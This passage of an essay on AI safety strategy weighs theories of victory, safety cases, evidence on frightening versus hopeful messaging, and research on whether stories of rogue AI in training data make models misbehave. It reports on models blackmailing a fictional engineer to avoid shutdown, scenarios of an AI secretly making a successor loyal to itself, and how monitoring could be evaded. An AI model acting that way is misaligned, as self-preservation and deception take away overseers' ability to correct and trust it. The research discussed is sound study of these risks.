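These are good arguments for a lot of everyday research, but they work best when there is time to correct mistakes. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that adapting to problems as they appear is usually right, and that if people could do that with AI, he would be tempted to work on something else. He thinks the case for telling stories in advance relies largely on the possibility that AI will advance much faster than anyone expects. The need for success stories therefore depends on whether people will get a second chance, the question on which Garriga-Alonso and Simon disagree.

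If researchers only fix known faults, such as jailbreaks, they also leave out work that may be needed later, such as setting up an international inspectorate. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and a country that waits until a model is clearly dangerous may start too late.

### When a success story misleads

The field may already have suffered from committing too early to one story of success. Three of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* said the field had underestimated public support and government policy. For a long time, most people in AI safety considered policy a dead end. They hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and have whoever built the first AGI use the solution. This plan amounted to a simple theory of victory, and it gave people a reason to neglect governments.

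Another such story was that careful people should build AI first. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the 17 thought the existence of these companies was probably bad, because they may have brought AGI closer and started a race. Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. Jamie Bernardi, however, thought OpenAI might have done good overall by releasing ChatGPT, which made the public and politicians pay attention. Either way, people have already carried out this strategy and can't easily reverse it.

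Success stories can also assume the wrong technology. Filan recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, because it was the exciting breakthrough of the time. Language models then took its place, and he thought people might be making the same mistake again.

A more alarming example is an essay on nuclear weapons, quoted by Convergence Analysis, that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote shortly after Hiroshima. His endgame was an international authority with sole power to make atomic bombs. To get there, he suggested that America might use its temporary monopoly to insist on disarmament almost everywhere else, and wrote that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". Einstein later said that such a war would involve a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, destruction worse than Germany's, and generations of policing the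 Soviet Union.

Bertrand Russell had a clear endgame and a strategy someone could act on, but he was too confident in the one clause about the harm it would do. A vivid description of permanent peace can make a terrible step towards it seem acceptable, and describing the peace an AI leviathan would bring creates the same temptation.

The world has so far avoided nuclear war without adopting Russell's plan or the world government that Einstein preferred. This isn't strong evidence that people can manage without a theory of victory, because even with a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, the world would have about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. Convergence Analysis doesn't count mutual deterrence as security, because deterrence works only as long as the nuclear powers behave rationally.

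None of this is a reason to do without success stories. People who had considered several stories would have been more likely to notice that the technical plan ignored governments or that Russell's plan began with a war. Ammann says that sketches of an endgame are useful because they have to fit the writer's best guess of how the world works and honest accounts of the risks. Readers can then object to particular omissions. One of her readers complained that she hadn't accounted for the "intelligence curse", the worry that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI does the valuable work.

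A more direct danger is that success stories make people feel safe. In the failure story Karnofsky published on Cold Takes, people test AI systems, and developers have to reach some level of safety before they can sell anything, so they fix the early problems. Misaligned AI still ends up running the world, because safety is hard to measure and competition is intense. Safety is hard to measure partly because, as Christiano described, tests can reward systems for merely looking good. Karnofsky elsewhere calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping for years.

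A success story that stopped at "developers test their systems and fix the faults" would describe the first half of this disaster fairly accurately. One that stopped at alignment would also be incomplete. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he would still work full time on AI if he knew every system would do exactly what its owners wanted. Publishing a success story without saying which dangers it leaves out is therefore dangerous, but that is a reason to write fuller ones.

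### Do safety cases supply the direction?

Developers who write a safety case have to show that their system is safe enough, so a critic who finds a gap doesn't need to prove that a disaster will follow. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, expressed the principle behind this when she told FAR AI in an interview that she assumes AI can cause problems unless she knows why it can't.

A developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Capability tests can support this argument, and Cotra hoped that they would show a trend towards danger several models in advance, and that the developer would by then have written down what to do. Once models are strong enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards would stop a dangerous model. Greenblatt wants researchers to check whether AI systems could get past those safeguards. If that argument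 also fails, the developer has to show that the model isn't deceiving anyone, and Hubinger thinks only interpretability can do this reliably.

Safety cases can guide research quite precisely. A company can see that it will soon be unable to argue that its models are too weak to do serious harm, and start collecting the evidence it will need next. This guidance is more useful than a general instruction to make AI safer, and it doesn't require anybody to agree on the ideal society.

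But a safety case covers one system. It doesn't stop a less careful company from building another, or show what a government should do with a perfectly obedient army of AI systems. It can't even establish how safe that one system needs to be, because that depends on what everyone else is doing.

Take the risk of 0.2% a year from Convergence Analysis's standard, and suppose that developers around the world release 20 potentially catastrophic systems a year. If the risks are independent and equal, each safety case would have to show that the chance of catastrophe is below about

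0.2% ÷ 20 = 0.01%

or one in 10,000. If an international agreement allowed only two such systems a year, one in 1,000 would be enough. A company can't work out this number by studying its own model. It needs some idea of how many systems the world will allow and who will be watching them, and a theory of victory would supply that.

Developers' broader plans can cover a little more than a safety case. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, as Convergence Analysis describes it, Anthropic prepares for alignment being easy, of intermediate difficulty or perhaps impossible. The company wants better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to tell how safe a system is. If alignment is easy, the techniques help developers build good systems and the measurements show that they are safe. If it is impossible, the techniques will fail, but the measurements could convince other people of the danger.

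This research plan is sensible because the same work is useful in all three cases. In the worst case, though, the plan ends with a company proving to the world that nobody can make advanced AI safe. That proof would do little good unless governments had already worked out how to stop everyone from building it.

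## Does writing mostly about failure cost AI safety public support?

Some critics complain that AI safety warns the public of disaster without offering much to hope for. They think people who keep hearing about the end of the world feel helpless and stop listening, whereas a good future gives them something to work for. So they expect more hopeful writing to attract voters, donors and talented recruits. The psychologist Per Espen Stoknes has made a similar case about climate change. He thinks apocalyptic stories contributed to political stalemate.

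Loss aversion (minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain) is only weak evidence that a warning moves people more than a promise. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who introduced the idea in 1979, asked people to choose between hypothetical gambles with known odds. Someone reading about human extinction doesn't know the odds and may not believe the story.

A message can win people's attention, make them concerned, persuade them to support a policy, or get them to act, for example by signing a petition or joining the field. It often does one of these without the others, but both arguments treat them all as public support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules. That didn't lead directly to support for regulation, which depended more on whether they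 thought the existing rules were adequate. So a widely read story about AI failure may do little to build support for a safety law.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

An unpublished experiment by a master's student at Oxford comes closest to testing the complaint. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles, all of which explained how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The frightening version focused on the dangers, the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

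| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the frightening article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the frightening article |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the frightening and hopeful articles |

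The frightening article raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, although readers found it less credible. The hopeful article produced the highest average support for a regulator, but its lead could easily be due to chance. The hopeful article seems to have worked partly by convincing people that regulation would be effective. People who felt hopeful were less keen on a pause, which makes sense because someone who thinks the problem is under control has less reason to want one.

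If this is right, a campaign for a regulator can probably use either tone, but a campaign for a pause would do better with fear. Neither tone made people disengage.

The experiment has serious limits. It used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the differences. With about 300 people in each group, it would usually detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations but would often miss a smaller one. The student also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and asked readers to interpret the results with caution.

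The hopeful article was also closer to a success story than to a positive vision, since it described people reducing the danger. Readers might have reacted differently to a description of how good the world would be afterwards.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

A different complaint is that people who worry about extinction will neglect the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. All were American except 1,500 in Britain. Some saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content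 rather than tone.

The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the last and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

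This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals forget about bias or job losses. But participants could worry about any number of issues, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Extinction could crowd out other subjects in newspapers and legislatures even if no reader became less concerned about them. The study also took place in a single sitting, so it didn't measure the effect of years of such headlines.

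Hoes and Gilardi don't answer the complaint about sticks and carrots either. Their positive headlines described AI's capabilities, not how people avoid its dangers. They asked some participants about petitions and policies, but the results they discuss cover how people judged AI's risks and benefits, and someone can judge a risk to be greater without acting on it.

### What campaigners have tested

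*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction is a poor subject for a public campaign because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and pay most attention to things connected with their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues come from three organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and want the public to demand stronger rules on AI.

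In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, they chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

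This method produces a ranking, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been highly persuasive. All six themes were about harm, so the test supports talking about unemployment instead of extinction but doesn't show whether hopeful messages would work better. Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality and mental health, so the scale of a disaster may put people off less than its strangeness does.

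Jobs may also be less useful to campaigners than their first-place ranking suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about work but rarely connected it with politics. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes more recent focus groups, held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts about AI and turned a dial to show what they thought of each passage. One script argued for safety rules and another for techno-optimism.

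The optimistic script did badly. People didn't believe its claims about miraculous improvements in health, food production and the economy, or that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. The safety script began with present problems, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with six policies:

- government testing of AI systems
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
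- stronger controls on chip exports
- freedom for states to pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

The July script supported its warnings of catastrophe with quotations from people who run AI companies, such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the August sessions, Engagious replaced the quotations with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, many were horrified, and warnings that had sounded speculative now seemed plausible.

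Engagious reported no sample size, so these results are only impressions. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. The optimistic script argued against the safety side, so its failure is weak evidence of how people would respond to a hopeful case for safety. But the test suggests that people are sceptical of promised miracles, which is a problem for anyone hoping to win support by describing a utopia.

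A real event may matter more than the tone of the writing. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues think it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many could remember the Second World War. The Hugging Face attack was tiny by comparison, but it gave campaigners a real event to point to.

### What fear does in health campaigns

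For decades, researchers have studied frightening messages about smoking, cancer and dangerous driving. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

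The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. They also found no difference on average between high and moderate fear, although the estimate was imprecise (anywhere from 0.34 in favour of moderate fear to 0.24 in favour of high fear). A writer who has already frightened the reader may gain nothing by making the story more frightening.

These findings weaken one of the arguments against talking about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found no support for any of them. However, readers of a leaflet about deaths from smoking can lower their own risk by quitting, while warnings that AI may kill everyone usually don't offer such an obvious way to live longer.

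Messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. Messages without one didn't backfire. Results varied widely between studies. In one by Wong and Cappella, the effect was −0.01 for low-efficacy messages and 0.81 for high-efficacy ones, but Wurtele and Maddux got their largest effect, 1.42, from a message with no efficacy statement.

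On average, though, this is the best evidence that success stories would increase public support. A success story can serve as an efficacy statement because it explains what would reduce the danger, which a positive vision that skips the transition doesn't do. The Oxford experiment and the focus groups also support this, since readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, and the script that worked for Engagious ended with things the government could do.

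This research may not apply well to AI, partly because an individual reader can't sign a treaty with China the way a smoker can quit smoking. Frightening messages also work better for things people do once than for things they must keep doing, so they are probably more useful for collecting signatures than for recruiting researchers. In addition, most of these studies don't measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

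### Promising gains or warning of losses

Tannenbaum and colleagues compared frightening messages with less frightening ones or none, not with hopeful ones. Other health researchers have compared descriptions of what people gain by doing something with descriptions of what they lose by not doing it. Gallagher and Updegraff (2012), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, combined 94 such studies. Messages about gains were slightly better at getting people to do things that prevent illness, such as exercising or giving up smoking. The correlation was 0.075 after a published correction, which means that the choice of message accounted for

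0.075² ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6% of the variation in what people did. It made no difference to attitudes or intentions, or to whether people went for tests that detect disease.

Other reviews found even less. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) covered 11,814 people and found no significant difference between the two kinds of message. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, a recent review of exercise messages, also found none for inactive adults, although messages about gains changed behaviour more in the general population. If loss aversion gave warnings a large advantage, these reviews should have found it. They offer only slightly more support for the idea that hopeful messages persuade better.

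This research, which advocates of hopeful writing about AI sometimes cite, only compares two ways of recommending the *same* action. For AI, the equivalent would be "a treaty will keep your family safe" and "without a treaty, your family will be in danger". A promise that AI will cure cancer instead describes what people gain from AI, and a reader could reasonably conclude that companies should develop AI faster. To turn it into an argument for safety, the writer has to explain why people will get the cure only if they first avoid the dangers.

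### The climate comparison

Climate change resembles AI more closely than smoking does, because the danger is shared and governments have to do most of the work. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes a test of 11 ways to encourage climate action, involving 59,508 people in 63 countries. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports that provoking negative emotions made people more willing to share information, but none of the 11 methods increased action that took effort.

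Negative emotion failed to increase effortful action, but so did the other methods, so the result doesn't show that hopeful messages work better. People will share something alarming because sharing is easy, but it is hard to get them to do anything that takes more effort, whatever the message.

A later set of tests, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, did find that some strategies worked better than others. It also found that telling people their carbon footprints didn't change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this. Campaigners can evidently spend years on a plausible idea that doesn't work, and AI safety groups could do the same with hopeful or frightening messages.

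The political reaction to climate messages is a more serious warning. In one experiment, right-leaning Americans responded to climate fear appeals with anger and counterarguments. AI doesn't seem to have divided the parties in the same way yet, since conservatives and liberals in the focus groups supported much the same policies. People have also had far less time to form opinions about AI than about the climate, so messages about AI may have larger effects, in either direction.

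### Worried people with other priorities

Many people say in polls that they are concerned about AI, which suggests that years of failure stories haven't made the public indifferent. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. In various polls about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and this figure was holding steady.

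Trippenbach and colleagues also report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. More people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind (42%) than thought they did (33%). Other research has found broad support for strong regulation. But people considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and several other problems.

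So concern and support for policy are fairly high, but priority is low. Low priority matters because politicians respond to voters who care a lot. Suppose 70% of voters favour a safety law and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of those in favour would change their vote over it, compared with 10% of those against. A politician who backs the law gains 1.4% of the vote and loses 3%. A campaign could fix this by making existing supporters care more, without persuading anyone new.

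Most of the public has probably never read a threat model or *AI 2027*, and most people in the focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack. That makes it less likely that AI safety is a low priority because people have heard so many failure stories that they have given up. Unemployment and war feel more immediate to most people. The polls predate the attack, so they may understate concern today.

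The wording of a question can also hide what people think. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people "do you think that AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society?" on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). Someone who expects AI either to cure most diseases or to kill everyone would have to choose a number near the middle, along with people who have no strong opinion. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, but it asks about daily life, so many of the concerned people may have been thinking of chatbots rather than extinction.

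*Governing Artificial Intelligence* included a separate question on whether AI "requires regulation", which is sensible because concern and support for policy can differ. Even support for "regulation" can be a misleading measure, since the conservatives in the focus groups distrusted "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific rules. Several liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Those liberals were already worried enough about AI, but they lacked a believable account of how the rules would work.

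### Recruits and donors

There is much less evidence on who joins AI safety or gives it money. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved people already in the field to act, and suggest that these people are unusual in this respect. If so, they are poor judges of what would attract everyone else, because they know the warnings worked on them but never meet the engineers and civil servants who read the same warnings and chose less gloomy work.

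On the other hand, the field may not need broad public support. A frightening article that leaves most people unmoved but gives a few a sense of urgency could be excellent for recruitment, even if it is poor for winning elections. The Oxford experiment provides some weak evidence for this, since the frightening article more than quadrupled the share of people who considered the risk extremely high. Nobody followed up to see whether any of them changed careers.

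An organisation that trains AI safety researchers could test this fairly cheaply. It could randomly show people an advertisement about either the danger or what success would take, then compare the number and quality of applications. If 1% of those who saw the first advertisement applied, the organisation would need to show each advertisement to about 7,700 people to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. It should also check how many recruits are still in the field two years later, because people drawn by hope might stay for a different length of time than people drawn by fear.

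### The "doomer" label

Opponents of AI regulation often call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers". In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the doomer narratives were wrong because no company had used rapidly self-improving AI to pull far ahead of the others. Two months later he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on AI's benefits, a year earlier, so hopeful writing doesn't always prevent the accusation.

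The label "doomer" is useful to opponents because it turns a question about evidence into one about temperament. It also groups together people who disagree, such as Christiano, who is relatively hopeful, and Soares, who thinks ruin very likely. Political money makes the label more effective. Trippenbach and colleagues note that several new American political funds exist to help elect legislators who would rather not regulate AI.

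No experiment described here tested whether the label "doomer" changes people's minds. In the July focus groups, warnings from company leaders didn't move conservatives, who might well have agreed that the warnings were fear-mongering. But they supported the six policies anyway. Engagious found in July that support for the policies didn't depend on worrying about future catastrophes. Calling someone a doomer is a weak argument against making companies report dangerous incidents, because a person can want that rule without believing that AI will kill anyone.

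The calls to slow AI development in 2026 are further evidence, though weak, that warnings haven't made the field unpopular with the public. *AI 2040* recommended a long delay, and Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, but forecasters and company leaders already follow the subject closely and have interests of their own. Amodei also said that recent events had convinced him. Trump, whose agreement mattered most, turned him down.

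Some of the conservative men in the focus groups agreed with a common objection to slowing down, that nothing would stop China from continuing. According to Engagious, most of them concluded that there should be a binding international agreement.

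## Can stories of AI failure make AI systems behave worse?

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including stories about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. Some researchers worry that models learn from these stories how AIs behave and then behave that way themselves, so stories meant as warnings could help cause the failures they describe.

### How the effect would work

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. To predict stories about rogue AIs, the model learns how those characters tend to behave, as it does with detectives and pirates. In post-training, developers teach the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant, but they can't cover every situation. If the assistant encounters something unfamiliar, such as an email saying that engineers are about to replace it, the model may make it act the way AIs usually do in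 stories about similar situations.

The last step is doubtful because training data also includes text about obedient computers, and models could just as easily learn from it that AI assistants are polite and do as people ask.

The worry that stories of AI failure could make AI systems behave worse predates the term "self-fulfilling misalignment". *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) credits essays going back to 2022, and *Positive Visions for AI* (Rudolf and Florence, 2024) also mentions the idea. Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, used the term in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He has been fairly cautious about the idea, and in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he says it is still "pretty hypothetical".

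### Training models on good and bad examples

Tice and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled test. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied only the training text about AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

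One model was trained on the ordinary data. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. Other models were trained on the ordinary data plus AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI does something harmful in the bad examples and behaves well in the good ones. Both kinds explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

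To measure misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 two-choice questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety texts. One question comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The good and bad examples covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no examples for the other 1,503, to test whether the effects carried over to new situations.

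The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the researchers had post-trained the models and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching examples | New questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
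| Bad examples added only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples added only at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Good examples helped by far the most, including on new questions. Filtering helped less. Bad examples spread throughout training had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the new ones, but bad examples at the end of training had a large effect.

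The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. It was also the model most inclined to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. Some of the difference between the ordinary and filtered models may therefore come from this habit rather than from stories about AI. The researchers also trained each version only once, so luck could have played a part. But guessing can't explain the 74% result, which is well above 50%.

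Post-training reduced the advantage of filtering from 14 percentage points to 6, and the advantage of good examples from 36 to 25. Surprisingly, it also left the model that had read bad examples throughout better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has learned a lot about it early. They have no clear explanation for why this model's behaviour improved sharply early in midtraining, while it was still reading bad examples at the same rate.

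This result is mildly reassuring because real failure stories are scattered across the web, much like the bad examples the researchers spread throughout training. It would be less reassuring if developers put a lot of safety writing into the text they use near the end of training.

### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's public summary of *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical post. In the full post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say that gaps in the company's safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training had consisted of conversations, whereas the blackmail test required Claude to use tools and act on its own. The researchers think Claude treated the test as the opening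 of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs act during pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction.

There is some good evidence that Claude fell back on what it learned in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which suggests that it partly abandoned the character it had learned in safety training. Training on stories about admirable AIs also improved Claude's behaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment, Anthropic combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Smaller Claude models that began with this kind of training still behaved better than those without it after later reinforcement learning, in which developers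 reward good behaviour.

The claim about science fiction has much less support. Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail people. Stories about AI behaving well could reduce blackmail whatever caused it, so a reduction wouldn't show that science fiction was the cause. The researchers also tried a remedy that didn't involve stories. They trained Claude on conversations in which a person, rather than Claude itself, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This almost eliminated misbehaviour in three tests where the starting rate was 22%.

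Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on very similar scenarios, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than those of later models.

### Is safety writing to blame?

News reports mostly blamed fiction. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, attributed the attempts to fictional stories online. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also quotes Anthropic's broader statement, which blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" and could include news, forum posts and research papers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) names discussions of AI safety as a possible source.

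None of these studies isolates the effect of safety researchers' writing. Tice and colleagues' filter removed documents that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also ones that mentioned MIRI, OpenAI or "large language models". It removed a news article about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI and a podcast transcript that included an advertisement for a networking course. Most of the words that triggered the filter most often were ordinary technical terms. The bad examples that Tice and colleagues added took their topics from safety writing, but AI models wrote the text, in the styles of research papers, news articles, textbooks, science fiction and film summaries.

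Fiction about well-behaved AIs has been studied a little more, with inconsistent results. Tice and colleagues added old novels to training data after rewriting them to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These were much less effective than short, factual-sounding documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The researchers think novels may spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models may be unable to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about deceiving their developers. Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because its models were more capable or because the stories explained the AI's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they aren't sure which features of the stories matter.

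Safety writing is probably a tiny share of models' training data. If LessWrong's roughly 20,000 posts on AI average 2,000 words, they total about 53 million tokens. That is 0.01% of the text in the Tice experiment, where the added examples made up about 1%. Training data may also contain copies of these posts and articles about them, so the real share could be several times larger. Anthropic got a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, so a small amount of text can have an effect if it comes late in training and is all of one kind, but web text about AI isn't usually concentrated like that.

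A commenter on Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data* proposed a more direct test: train a small model on Yudkowsky's writing or on stories about misaligned AI and see whether it becomes more misaligned. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed and that it would be more interesting to scatter such text through the pretraining data. Researchers could also remove one kind of text at a time. They could train an ordinary model and four others, each without one of the following: fiction, news, safety writing or other technical papers. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so these five would cost about $175,000. Training each version three times would cost about $525,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

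### Does later training matter more?

AI Futures Project thinks pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more. It wrote *AI 2027*, so it has an obvious interest in failure stories being harmless, but a good deal of evidence supports its view. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models about the same size as those in the Tice experiment, chose the bad action only 8% and 13% of the time after their own post-training. OLMo 2, which had no special treatment with good examples, did slightly better than the model that had read them throughout. GPT-5.2, a far more capable model with extensive alignment training, chose the bad action less than 1% of the time.

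Later training can also undo the benefits of good examples. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money and extreme sports, and all of them became broadly misaligned, whatever they had read about AI before. Harmless extra training, mostly on programming and multiple-choice questions, left their behaviour about the same. (An earlier write-up of *Alignment Pretraining* had reported that harmless training made models drift back towards their behaviour before post-training, but the revised paper found no such drift.)

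The closest thing to a failed replication is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which found that good examples improved behaviour under favourable conditions but only sometimes improved behaviour that the examples couldn't demonstrate. Small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override the good examples, so later data can probably override bad examples too. The main experiments used a single, fairly simple setting, and the researchers say a better training method might have produced better results.

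But developers have to notice a problem before they can train it away. Anthropic's safety training worked well for chatbots but proved inadequate when Claude began to act on its own. Pretraining probably matters most in situations like this, which developers didn't anticipate, and developers are likely to keep giving AI systems new kinds of work.

A reader of AI Futures Project's argument raised another exception. A sufficiently clever model might avoid trying the behaviour that developers want to reward, so that training couldn't reinforce it. The reader thought it very unlikely that pretraining alone would produce such a model. Tice and colleagues have a related hope that a model with good tendencies from the start would be less likely to acquire a bad goal early in post-training and then hide it, but they haven't tested this.

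### Writing less, filtering or adding good examples

If safety writers published fewer failure stories, AI systems would still be trained on the existing ones, along with decades of science fiction. Any one writer contributes almost nothing to a model's training data, so writing fewer of these stories would have very little benefit. It would also deprive researchers and governments of threat models they need to prevent disasters.

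Filtering lets people write what they like, because developers decide what the model reads. But a crude filter removes a lot of harmless text, and a model that has never read about deceptive AI would be a poor assistant to someone researching it or to an official who wants to know what could go wrong. Filtering also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues' filtered model scored higher than the ordinary one on a test of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to random.

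A narrower filter makes more sense, such as one that removes detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Those accounts could help a model work out when it isn't being monitored, and most users wouldn't miss them. The commenter under Turner's post also mentioned two ways to control what a model learns without removing text. In conditional pretraining, developers label good and bad text so that they can later ask the model for only the good kind. In gradient routing, they confine what the model learns from chosen documents to one part of the network, which they can then switch off.

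Adding good examples looks like the best of the three remedies so far. In the Tice experiment it helped more than filtering, and doing both was only slightly better than adding examples alone. It is also cheap, at about $500 per billion tokens of AI-written text. However, the models scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower across seven tests of general ability. A developer with bad intentions could also use the method to teach bad values, and the results of *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* suggest that nobody should rely on it alone.

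The text that helped in these experiments shows AIs behaving well, which isn't what people usually mean when they ask for success stories. A story in which inspectors catch a treacherous AI ends well for humanity but still depicts a treacherous AI. Christiano's "whimper" has no villain for a model to imitate, even though it ends badly. Many of the good examples in the Tice experiment describe the danger openly. The AI sees that it could deceive its developers or gain power, considers doing so, and explains why it won't.
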